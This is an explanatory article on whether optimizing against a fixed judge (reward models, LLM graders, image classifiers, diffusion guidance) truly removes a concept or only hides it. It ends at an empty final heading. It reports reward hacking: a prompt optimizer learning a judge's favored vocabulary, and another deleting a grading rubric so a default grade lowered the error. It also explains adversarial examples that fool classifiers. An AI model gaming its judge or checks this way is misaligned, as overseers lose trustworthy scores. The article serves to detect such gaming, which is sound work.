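# Does optimizing against a frozen judge remove a concept or merely hide it?

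## What removing and hiding mean, and how to tell them apart

In machine learning, one program is often trained to improve its score from another. For example, an image generator may learn to produce pictures that a nudity classifier passes, or a chatbot may learn to write answers that a model of human preferences rates highly. The scoring program is a frozen judge if its parameters stay fixed throughout training. Freezing the judge makes scores easy to compare across a training run, but the judge's mistakes also stay fixed while the other program trains against them. A better score from the nudity classifier could therefore mean that the pictures contain less nudity, or that they contain as much as before in a form the classifier misses.

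Let x be an output, such as a picture or an answer. Let c(x) be the concept, the property the judge's builders want it to measure, and let s(x) be the judge's score. An optimizer changes x, or the model that produces x, to move s(x). It has no access to c(x), and the question is whether and how c(x) changed as s(x) moved.

Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that over-optimization resembles overfitting but is a different problem. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimized model can score well on new examples too, because the score itself is flawed. New test questions will not expose the problem if the same judge marks the answers.

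### Judges and optimizers

A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an input and returns a number for each category, such as a 97% probability that a picture shows a dog. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its builders show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the network to give that answer the higher score. In the usual form, if the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A one-point lead gives a probability of about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another from the same model. A language model can also serve as a judge directly by reading the answer along with instructions or a checklist and writing out a grade.

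The most direct way to push a score is to follow its gradient. For a picture, the gradient is a list with one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the score changes with that value. The optimizer nudges all the pixels in the direction that improves the score, computes the gradient again at the new picture, and repeats. Computing the gradient requires access to the judge's internals. The calculation can also be extended through the picture to the parameters of the generator that made it, so that each step changes the generator.

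Text is made of discrete words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so developers usually use reinforcement learning to optimize a language model against a judge. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This procedure needs only the judge's scores. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and doesn't change the model. The model writes n answers, and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

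Optimization pressure is how hard any of these methods pushes. We can measure it by counting gradient steps or samples, or by how far the outputs have moved from where they started. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under P than under the original distribution Q. It is zero when the two distributions agree. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an output that has become ten times as probable contributes a value of 2.3 nats to the average. In reinforcement learning, practitioners commonly subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

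For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) traces to earlier theoretical work. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers moves the distribution by about 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 by about 10, so pressure grows slowly with the number of samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL to get a similar effect, so they advise against using KL to compare methods.

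How far a model's output distribution has moved also doesn't show whether the judge's error has grown or shrunk. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three outputs that are equally likely at first and equally worthless. The judge gives one of them full marks, so it overrates the model by 0.33 on average. A shift of 0.280 nats that moves probability away from the overrated output cuts this error to 0.15, while a shift of only 0.013 nats that moves probability towards it raises the error to 0.40.

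### Removal, hiding and replacement

Removal is the desired outcome, in which the score improves because the concept itself has changed as intended. For example, the nude figure is gone and an ordinary picture remains. The word is slightly awkward when the concept is a merit, such as the quality of a text. In that case, removal means that the text itself got better.

In hiding, the score improves while the concept stays the same. Wahi reports an example from a commercial system, where an optimizer repeatedly rewrote the prompt of a document-reviewing model. One part of the evaluation used a language model to judge whether the reviewer's reasons matched the reference reasons. After one rewrite, the pass rate on that part rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favored, but the system's precision in identifying actual defects did not change.

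Replacement covers cases where the concept is gone but another defect takes its place or the output is ruined. Wahi (2026) describes a drastic case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. An optimizer was rewriting the instructions of a model that graded code from 1 to 5, to reduce the average distance between its grades and a set of reference grades. It deleted the grading rubric and left a placeholder. The model then returned prose without grades, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 everywhere. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference average than the old scattered 4s and 5s. The optimizer had removed the old grader's errors by stopping the model from grading at all. Erasing a concept from a model's internal representation risks milder damage. The representation encodes many concepts, often correlated with the target, and Avitan, Goldberg and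 Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that removing one can damage the others. Whether replacement counts as failure depends on the purpose. For example, a garbled picture is acceptable if the only goal is to keep nudity off a website, but not if someone needs a usable picture.

Removing and hiding usually occur together, so it is more useful to ask what share of the change in score is real. Wahi's first paper illustrates this with a small numerical model. A generator has five possible outputs, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true qualities are 0, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10. The judge scores them 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00, so it ranks the three common outputs correctly but badly overrates the two rare ones. Best-of-n sampling on these values gives the following averages.

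| Samples n | Judge's score | True quality | Real share of the gain since n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | – |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.624 | 91% |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 78% |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 | 7% |

With still more samples, the judge's score approaches 1.00 and true quality falls to 0.10, well below the starting point. The judge is the same in every row, so the real share depends on both the judge and the pressure. It also matters which outputs the judge overrates. In a variant where it overrates the most common output, selection lowers true quality from the start. A judge that overrates every output by the same amount does not harm selection, because it still ranks them correctly.

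Gao and colleagues give a formula for a simpler situation, in which the score is true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. If an output scores above the average, its expected gain in true quality is its gain in score multiplied by V/(V + N), where V is the variance of quality and N the variance of the noise. If N is a quarter of V, 80% of the gain is real, and if they are equal, half of it is. Under these assumptions, expected true quality always rises with the score. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so independent noise cannot fully explain the result. They suspect that strong optimization carries outputs beyond the range on which the judge was reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

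The same rise and fall appears in recent training runs. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using a weaker language model with a checklist as the judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points over the run. Someone who looked only at the end could mistake the whole run for hiding, even though both scores improved over about the first 240 steps.

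The gap at the end also includes whatever error the judge had at the beginning. If a judge wrongly accepted 10% of answers before optimization and 12% afterwards, optimization added only two percentage points of error. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of models in training on mathematics problems, accounts for this in its definition of exploitation. Every ten steps, it measures the share of outputs that are wrong by the reference answer, accepted by the judge, and of one particular kind. It records exploitation only when that share is at least five percentage points above its value at step 0 in two consecutive measurements.

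### Three tests

The easiest check is to use a held-out judge, which is a judge of the same concept that wasn't used in the optimization. For reward models, researchers commonly split the preference data in half, train one model on each half, optimize against one, and monitor the other's score. If the frozen judge's score improves and the held-out judge's score does not, the optimizer is probably exploiting a peculiarity of the frozen judge. If both scores improve, that is some evidence of removal, but the judges may share a flaw. For example, two networks trained on similar data can both reward length instead of quality. Some designers also train a judge to withstand small changes to its input. This makes the judge harder to fool, but an improved score could still mean that the concept is only hidden.

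Wahi distinguishes testing on new inputs from testing with a new judge. Unseen inputs can reveal that a system has memorized its test cases, but they miss a shortcut that works on the judge for every input. A second judge can expose that shortcut, though the test may still be limited to the same narrow range of inputs.

A fresh judge is a new classifier trained after the optimization, on the optimized outputs. Researchers run the optimizer on pictures that did and did not originally contain the concept, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart and test it on optimized pictures that were not in its training set. If it succeeds, the optimized outputs still carry some trace that separates the groups. The trace may be the concept in a form that the frozen judge missed, or it may be something the optimizer introduced. If the concept is nudity, for example, an optimizer that changes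 the nude pictures heavily and the others barely will leave marks on the first group, and a classifier can learn those marks even if no nudity remains. Editing the comparison pictures equally heavily reduces this problem but seldom eliminates it. Failure of a fresh judge is also hard to interpret, because a small network trained on few examples will miss things that a better one would find.

Ground truth, where available, is more conclusive than either of these. It can come from people who read or look at the outputs, or from a mechanical check, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. A mechanical check is unaffected by a confident tone, but it covers only what it tests, and faulty reasoning can still produce a correct final answer. The reference labels may also be wrong. In Wahi's commercial system, one corrupted label led the optimizer to delete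 correct compliance rules to match it. In the same system's code-quality benchmark, engineers graded only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their grades graded the rest.

In many experiments, researchers cannot afford human readers at every step, so they use a gold judge, a stronger or larger model whose score they treat as the truth. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters as their gold judge. This design measures exactly how far the frozen judge departs from the gold judge, but it cannot measure how far the gold judge departs from what people want. Yang and colleagues allow for this limit by not interpreting the size of the gap between their two judges, because a fixed bias in either one would shift its curve up or down. Their evidence is that one curve falls while the other rises, which a fixed bias cannot cause. A gold judge whose errors change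 as the policy changes could still cause this divergence, so they also looked at which checklist items the training judge had wrongly credited, and found template-like answers that fitted a shortcut.

### An invented example

Suppose a forum operator has 100 rude comments and a frozen classifier for rudeness. A rewriting program edits each comment for a fixed number of rounds to get the classifier's rudeness score as low as it can. The operator puts 100 polite comments through the same rounds for comparison. A held-out classifier from another company then rates the results. The operator also trains a new classifier, the fresh judge, on other rewritten comments labeled by whether the original was rude, and compares it with a classifier of the same design trained on unedited comments. Finally, people read everything. All the figures are made up.

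| Out of 100 rude comments | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge: rude | 96 | 4 |
| Held-out judge: rude | 94 | 50 |
| Fresh judge: rude | 95 | 78 |
| Human readers: rude | 95 | 70 |
| Human readers: unreadable | 0 | 10 |

The frozen judge's count of rude comments has dropped by 92 and the human count by 25, so the rudeness is actually gone in about 27% of the apparent improvement. Ten of those 25 comments are now gibberish, which is replacement, leaving 15 clean removals, or 16% of the judge's drop. The other 67 comments, nearly three quarters of the drop, are cases of hiding.

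The held-out judge's count fell by 44, which was the right direction but the wrong amount. That drop would suggest that almost half of the improvement was real, but the judge missed at least 20 comments that people still found rude, perhaps because both classifiers had learned from ordinary spelling and neither recognized an insult with a letter swapped. The fresh judge comes closer to the human count but overshoots it. Suppose the operator looks through its 78 hits and finds the 70 rude comments plus eight of the unreadable ones. None of the polite comments had turned into gibberish, so gibberish had become a reliable sign that the original was rude. In those eight comments, the old rudeness was gone and the fresh judge was detecting the gibberish.

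Different human counts would have changed the verdict, even with the same results from the frozen judge. Five rude comments and no unreadable ones would have meant that the rudeness was removed in almost every case, while 95 rude comments would have meant that it was hidden. The human counts can also be wrong, because a reader from outside the forum can miss a coded insult that its target would understand at once.

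### Absence from outputs and absence inside the model

An output can lack a concept that the model behind it could still produce. Most experiments with frozen judges examine outputs, such as whether pictures contain nudity or answers are true. Work such as that of Avitan and colleagues is an exception, because the x being optimized is itself the list of numbers that represents an input inside a model. Claims that a model has lost a concept need a different kind of evidence, and research on image generators shows how much a model's outputs can differ from what it can still produce.

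*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) examines seven methods for erasing an object or artistic style from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and cleans it up step by step into a picture. The paper distinguishes avoidance, in which the model is steered away from a concept it could still draw, from removal, which destroys the ability to draw it. Prompting the model with the concept's name does not separate the two. After erasure with UCE, a method that edits the part of the network through which the prompt guides the picture, a classifier recognized the erased concept in only 4.4% of images. When the researchers searched for an artificial input that would bring the concept back, the figure rose to 71.2%. For STEREO, a method that searches for such inputs during erasure, the same test raised the figure from 0.0%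 to 6.3%.

STEREO did less well when the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the image. The erased concept then appeared in 21.2% of images, compared with 3.2% when the original model ran only the first five steps. Because the unfinished image already contains a hint of the concept, this result is weaker evidence that the edited model still stores the concept than if it had returned from text alone. STEREO's more thorough erasure also did more damage to other abilities. When the models generated images of unrelated concepts, the classifier recognized the requested content in 52.8% of the STEREO model's images and 75.0% of the UCE model's.

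## Changing a picture to lower an image classifier's score

The simplest case of optimizing against a frozen judge involves one picture, one image classifier and no generator. The optimizer takes gradient steps on the pixels to lower the classifier's score, and anyone can then look at the picture to see whether the object has changed.

Changing a picture to lower an ordinary classifier's score for a concept usually hasn't removed the concept from the picture. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture a chosen wrong label. They altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, had labeled correctly, until it labeled them all "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness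 levels in a standard digital image. People could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. Szegedy and colleagues named such pictures adversarial examples.

The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Optimized changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

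Networks that had played no part in the search also misclassified some of these pictures, an effect known as transfer. Of the examples built against one small digit classifier, another with fewer units misclassified 20.3%, a simple linear classifier 38.2%, and a third type of network only 2.7%. Larger random noise caused no errors in the network with fewer units.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step is often enough to make a network mislabel a picture. Their method moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount ε, depending on the sign of its gradient. At ε = 0.25, people can still easily read altered handwritten digits, but one network mislabeled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much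 like linear functions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results.

Suppose a linear judge has a weight of 1 on the one coordinate that carries the concept and 0.1 on each of 10,000 others. Each coordinate may move by at most 0.01. To lower the score as far as possible, the optimizer moves every coordinate down by the full amount:

- The concept coordinate contributes 1 × 0.01 = 0.01.
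- The others contribute 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10.
- The total drop is 10.01, of which the concept accounts for about 0.1%.

If the judge reports the concept whenever the score is above 0, a picture that started at 5 ends at −5.01 and passes, even though the concept is almost untouched. If each coordinate instead moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically change by only about 0.1.

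The linear account may also explain why adversarial examples transfer. If separately trained networks learn roughly the same weights from similar data, a change that lowers one network's score will tend to lower the others' scores too. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier the examples built against a deeper network. When both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

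### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The judge might put weight on those 10,000 other coordinates through accidents of training, or because they carry real information about the label. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a mathematical model of the second case. One strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, and many weak features each lean slightly toward it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is right only about 51% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An optimizer that shifts each weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class reverses these means, so the average is right only about 0.1% of the time. A shift of 0.06 barely changes the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1.

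In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such features in real photographs. They called a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it stays correlated after the worst small change an optimizer can make to the picture. Non-robust features are useful, but their correlation disappears or reverses under such changes.

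To isolate them, the researchers took each training picture, chose a target class, and changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it that class. They then relabeled the picture to match. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat", and the only evidence for "cat" was the invisible change. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They chose the target class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labeling every dog "cat". They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups larger photographs into nine kinds of animal.

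| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy, so the new classifier had learned something true about real photographs from the invisible changes. In the random version, the changes can also slightly strengthen visible features, and Gabriel Goh, who examined the experiment, found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, visible features point to the wrong answer. A classifier that had learned to call everything that looks like a dog a "cat" would get every real dog wrong, so the 43.7% accuracy under this rule is stronger evidence for non-robust features.

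If these patterns are in the photographs and not specific to one network, separately trained classifiers should learn many of the same patterns, and a change that reverses those patterns should fool all the classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabeled pictures.

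This complicates the distinction between removing and hiding. When an optimizer lowers a "dog" score in this way, it may remove evidence that the classifier was right to use, since the pattern does accompany dogs in ordinary photographs. But people mean the animal when they say "dog", and the animal is still there, so by their standard the concept is hidden. A held-out judge could also miss the animal if it learned the same patterns in training.

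Not every adversarial example works this way. The researcher Preetum Nakkiran built some that do not transfer to other classifiers, and a classifier trained on them does not learn to recognize real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights. A held-out judge is much more likely to expose these. The line between visible and invisible features may also be less sharp than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are responses to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

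### Training the judge against the optimizer

Adversarial training aims to make a classifier resist these changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss, which is high when the classifier gets the label wrong. E is the average over the training data. S is the set of allowed changes δ, such as those that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. For each batch of pictures, the training program holds θ fixed and takes several gradient steps to find a δ that raises the loss, moving δ back into S whenever a step takes it outside. It then updates θ so that the classifier gives the altered pictures their original labels. After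 training, the classifier can serve as a frozen judge.

In the linear example, the greatest possible drop in score is 0.01 times the sum of the absolute weights, or 10.01. Adversarial training pushes the judge's 10,000 small weights toward zero. If they all reached zero, the same optimizer could lower the score by only 0.01, all of it by changing the concept coordinate. To get the full drop of 10.01, it would have to move that coordinate by 10.01. The judge would also lose any correct information the other coordinates carried. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both cases.

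### When the object does change

Real robust classifiers are much less clean than that idealized judge, but optimizing against them has a very different effect. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran gradient steps on the pixels against adversarially trained classifiers. One was trained only to tell horses from zebras, so raising its "zebra" score lowered its "horse" score. The steps added stripes to the horse. Optimizing against similar classifiers turned apples into oranges and summer scenes into winter ones. The optimizer could change the picture much more than the classifier had been trained to withstand. For horses and zebras, the limit on the total change was 5 during training and 60 during optimization.

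The larger distance does not explain the difference by itself. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) compares three classifiers using changes of equal total size. The changes made against the ordinary classifier produced a grainy version of the original picture, while those made against the adversarially trained one produced visible features of the target class. Those features also appeared with a third classifier, made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of the picture, so the effect is not specific to adversarial training. Gradients that change a picture in ways that make sense to people are called perceptually aligned, and *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses them to steer an image generator.

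The pictures still had flaws. Those that Kaur and colleagues made often lacked overall coherence, and one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. Santurkar and colleagues generated ImageNet pictures from blurry random starting points and scored them on two measures. On the Inception Score, which uses another classifier and is higher when its labels are confident and varied, the pictures got 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator of the time. On the second measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, they did much worse than BigGAN (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures were still partly adversarial examples that transferred to the classifier behind the Inception Score. If so, the Inception Score overstated the pictures' quality even though its classifier had not been used to make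 them.

One failure had a different cause. A horse and zebra classifier trained to resist a different kind of small change still learned the wrong visible feature. It appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and optimizing a zebra picture toward "horse" did not produce a plausible horse. Outright failures like this are easy to spot, but the evidence for the successes also came mainly from looking at pictures. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of the field, points out that claims about robust models matching human vision relied mostly on visualizations.

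### A proposed explanation

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a geometric explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Most possible grids of pixel values look like static. Natural pictures lie on a thin, curved surface among them, called a manifold. The gradient at any picture on this surface has one part that runs along the surface, toward other natural pictures, and another that points off it at a right angle.

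Suppose the part of the gradient along the surface of natural pictures has length 3 and the part off it has length 4. The off-surface part then makes up 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length, and following the gradient adds mostly noise. If training shrinks that part to length 1, its share falls to 10%, and a step mostly moves the picture toward another natural one. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random changes, this share equals the share of the classifier's response that comes from moving off the surface. So if a classifier is much less sensitive off the surface than along it, its gradients must mostly follow the surface.

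Robust training penalizes a classifier's sensitivity to changes in every direction. The classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface where natural pictures lie to tell a horse from a zebra. Sensitivity off the surface doesn't improve accuracy on those pictures, so robust training should reduce it first. Experiments on CIFAR-10 by Srinivas and colleagues fit this account. As they strengthened the robustness penalty, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. With still stronger penalties, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The classifier's gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths.

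*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) also provides evidence for the reverse effect. Classifiers trained directly to have perceptually aligned gradients became significantly more robust.

The explanation is incomplete. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof that robust training makes classifiers less sensitive off the surface. To measure how natural the gradients looked, they also used a metric based on AlexNet, which Szegedy and colleagues had fooled with nearly invisible changes. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found help to classify natural pictures, so the argument that useless sensitivity disappears first cannot fully explain why robust classifiers stop using them.

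### Where robustness and transfer stand

The best robust classifiers often fail even against the small changes they train on. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four attacks.

| Most robust model for | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
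|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is well above the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 against their own strongest attacks. But the attacks still change about a fifth of the labels that each model gets right on unaltered pictures. Progress on the leaderboard also seems to have slowed, since in July 2026 its newest entry was from 2024. Robust models were also less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

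Transfer depends on how the optimizer searches as well as on the two classifiers, so no single number describes it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) covers many methods designed to increase transfer, some as recent as 2025. Several resize the picture, change its style or mask parts of it during the search.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust classifiers with people on pictures far outside the range of small changes used in training. They adjusted the inputs to an image generator until two robust classifiers confidently gave the resulting picture different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures using pairs drawn from four classifiers, and ten people chose between the two labels for each picture.

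On pictures aimed at them, the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers compared on each picture always disagreed, so each human answer matched exactly one of them. But no classifier did much better than the others. In simulations, one whose judgments matched people's would have agreed with them about 86% of the time, even on pictures aimed at it.

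Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Some of the errors were therefore specific to the classifiers the optimizer had targeted, but others were common to robust classifiers in general. Among the 17, those with higher accuracy under attack did not clearly agree more often with people.

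## Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

An optimizer that edits pixels directly can produce any grid of colors, including ones that don't look like real pictures. Classifier guidance restricts the output by having a diffusion model generate the picture and using the classifier's gradient only to adjust each step. If the diffusion model keeps its output close to real pictures, invisible changes that fool the classifier may become too hard to make, and improving the classifier's score may require visible changes.

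### Deriving classifier guidance

A diffusion model learns from pictures mixed with random noise. At noise level t, the mixture is

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and α_t falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from x_t. At each step of generating a picture, the sampler removes some of the predicted noise and often adds a little fresh noise.

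The noise prediction also gives the direction in which a small change makes x_t more probable. This direction is the gradient ∇ log p_t(x), where p_t(x) is the probability density of noisy pictures at level t. Researchers call it the model's score, but it is unrelated to a judge's score, so "denoising direction" is a clearer name.

To generate a picture with a label y, such as "zebra" or "safe", the sampler needs the gradient of log p_t(x | y) instead. Bayes' rule gives

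p_t(x | y) = p_t(x) · p_t(y | x) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(y) drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on x:

∇ log p_t(x | y) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log p_t(y | x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and a classifier that estimates the label from a noisy picture supplies the second. Developers usually multiply the classifier's term by a guidance scale w, aiming for a distribution proportional to p_t(x) · p_t(y | x)^w. Suppose two pictures are equally probable under the diffusion model, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for the label. The sampler should produce the first picture 1.5 times as often as the second at w = 1, and about 58 times as often at w = 10. A larger scale therefore gives less varied pictures that the classifier labels more confidently. The sampler matches this formula only approximately.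 *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* cites a proof that scales other than 1 do not generally correspond to a valid probability distribution.

The denoising direction counteracts the classifier's gradient, most strongly for changes that are rare in real pictures. Suppose real pictures vary along two coordinates, both normally distributed around 0. One measures visible stripes, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other measures a faint texture, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier's log-probability for "zebra" rises by 1 per unit of either. Plain gradient steps would move both coordinates equally for as long as the optimizer ran. In the guided distribution, the average of each coordinate shifts by w times its variance times the classifier's slope. At w = 1, the stripes shift by 1 and the texture by only 0.01.

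If the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the texture, the texture shifts by 0.1, or one standard deviation, and adds as much to the log-probability as the stripes do. At w = 10, both averages are ten standard deviations from the center, far outside the range of real pictures. The restraint can therefore fail if the classifier is too sensitive to invisible patterns or the guidance scale is too large.

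### Signs that guidance exploits the classifier

Guidance improves the usual measures of picture quality, such as FID. FID runs real and generated pictures through a classifier called Inception and compares the statistics of its internal features, with lower values being better. In 2021, Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans suggested that following a classifier's gradient at every step resembles an adversarial attack on Inception, so FID could improve without the pictures looking any better. They proposed classifier-free guidance, which replaces the separate classifier with two predictions from one diffusion model, one made with the label and one without it. The sampler exaggerates the difference between the two.

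Classifier guidance normally uses a noise-aware classifier, which is trained on noisy pictures and receives the noise level as an input. An off-the-shelf classifier is trained only on clean pictures, so the sampler first estimates the clean picture by putting the predicted noise into the mixing formula and solving for x₀. It then follows the classifier's gradient through this estimate.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, found that off-the-shelf classifiers are more prone to adversarial gradients than noise-aware ones. Part of their explanation is that noise-aware training smooths the loss, with an effect similar to averaging it over noise. If a loss lies between 0 and C, averaging it over noise with standard deviation σ limits its slope to about 0.8 × C/σ, however jagged the original loss was. For C = 1, the limit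 is 1.6 at σ = 0.5 but 16 at σ = 0.05, so the guarantee weakens toward the end of sampling, when little noise remains.

They also took 1,000 gradient steps on random backgrounds without a diffusion model. The steps produced pictures that resembled the target birds when they used a noise-aware classifier, but nothing recognizable when they used an off-the-shelf ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

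Adding the diffusion model did not always prevent this failure. Shen and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird" and plotted the classifier's loss in one successful run and one failed run. The loss reached a low level in both, but the failed run did not produce the intended bird, even though every step included the denoising direction.

As one remedy, they averaged the gradient over random shifts, resizings, color changes and cutouts of the estimated picture, so that a change had to work on many versions at once. They combined this with an adaptive step size and used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, to guide pictures toward text prompts. To avoid rewarding adversarial pictures, they used a larger version of CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the prompts. Their method scored 27.7, compared with 24.3 to 25.9 for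 four earlier methods. The larger CLIP is a held-out judge, but it belongs to the same family as the guiding one and may share its errors.

In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) compared the two types of classifier on a much simpler task. They made pictures of four kinds of sports ball on a white background and trained two classifiers with the same architecture, one on clean pictures and one on noisy ones. Both were right about 99% of the time on clean pictures. On noisy pictures, the noise-trained classifier was right 64.1% of the time and the clean-trained one 26.65%, barely better than guessing.

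They then used each classifier to guide 64 pictures. For the clean-trained classifier, they also tried two aids, the clean-picture estimate and Adam. Adam is an optimization method that smooths the gradient using earlier steps and adjusts its size. The guiding classifier itself decided whether each picture showed the target ball.

| Guiding classifier | Pictures accepted as the target | FID |
|---|---|---|
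| Noise-trained | 96.88% | 26.6 |
| Clean-trained | 15.63% | 126.5 |
| Clean-trained, with clean-picture estimate | 39.06% | 103.3 |
| Clean-trained, with Adam | 15.63% | 127.5 |
| Clean-trained, with both | 85.94% | 24.3 |

The clean-trained classifier rejected most of the pictures it had guided, so its poor result is not an example of hiding. Its gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions from one step to the next, so the sampler made little progress even on the classifier's own score. With both aids, acceptance and FID improved together. FID provides some outside evidence here because Vaeth and colleagues compared the results with real pictures of the target ball. But 64 pictures are too few to read much into the difference between 24.3 and 26.6.

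### Robust classifiers and a mathematical guarantee

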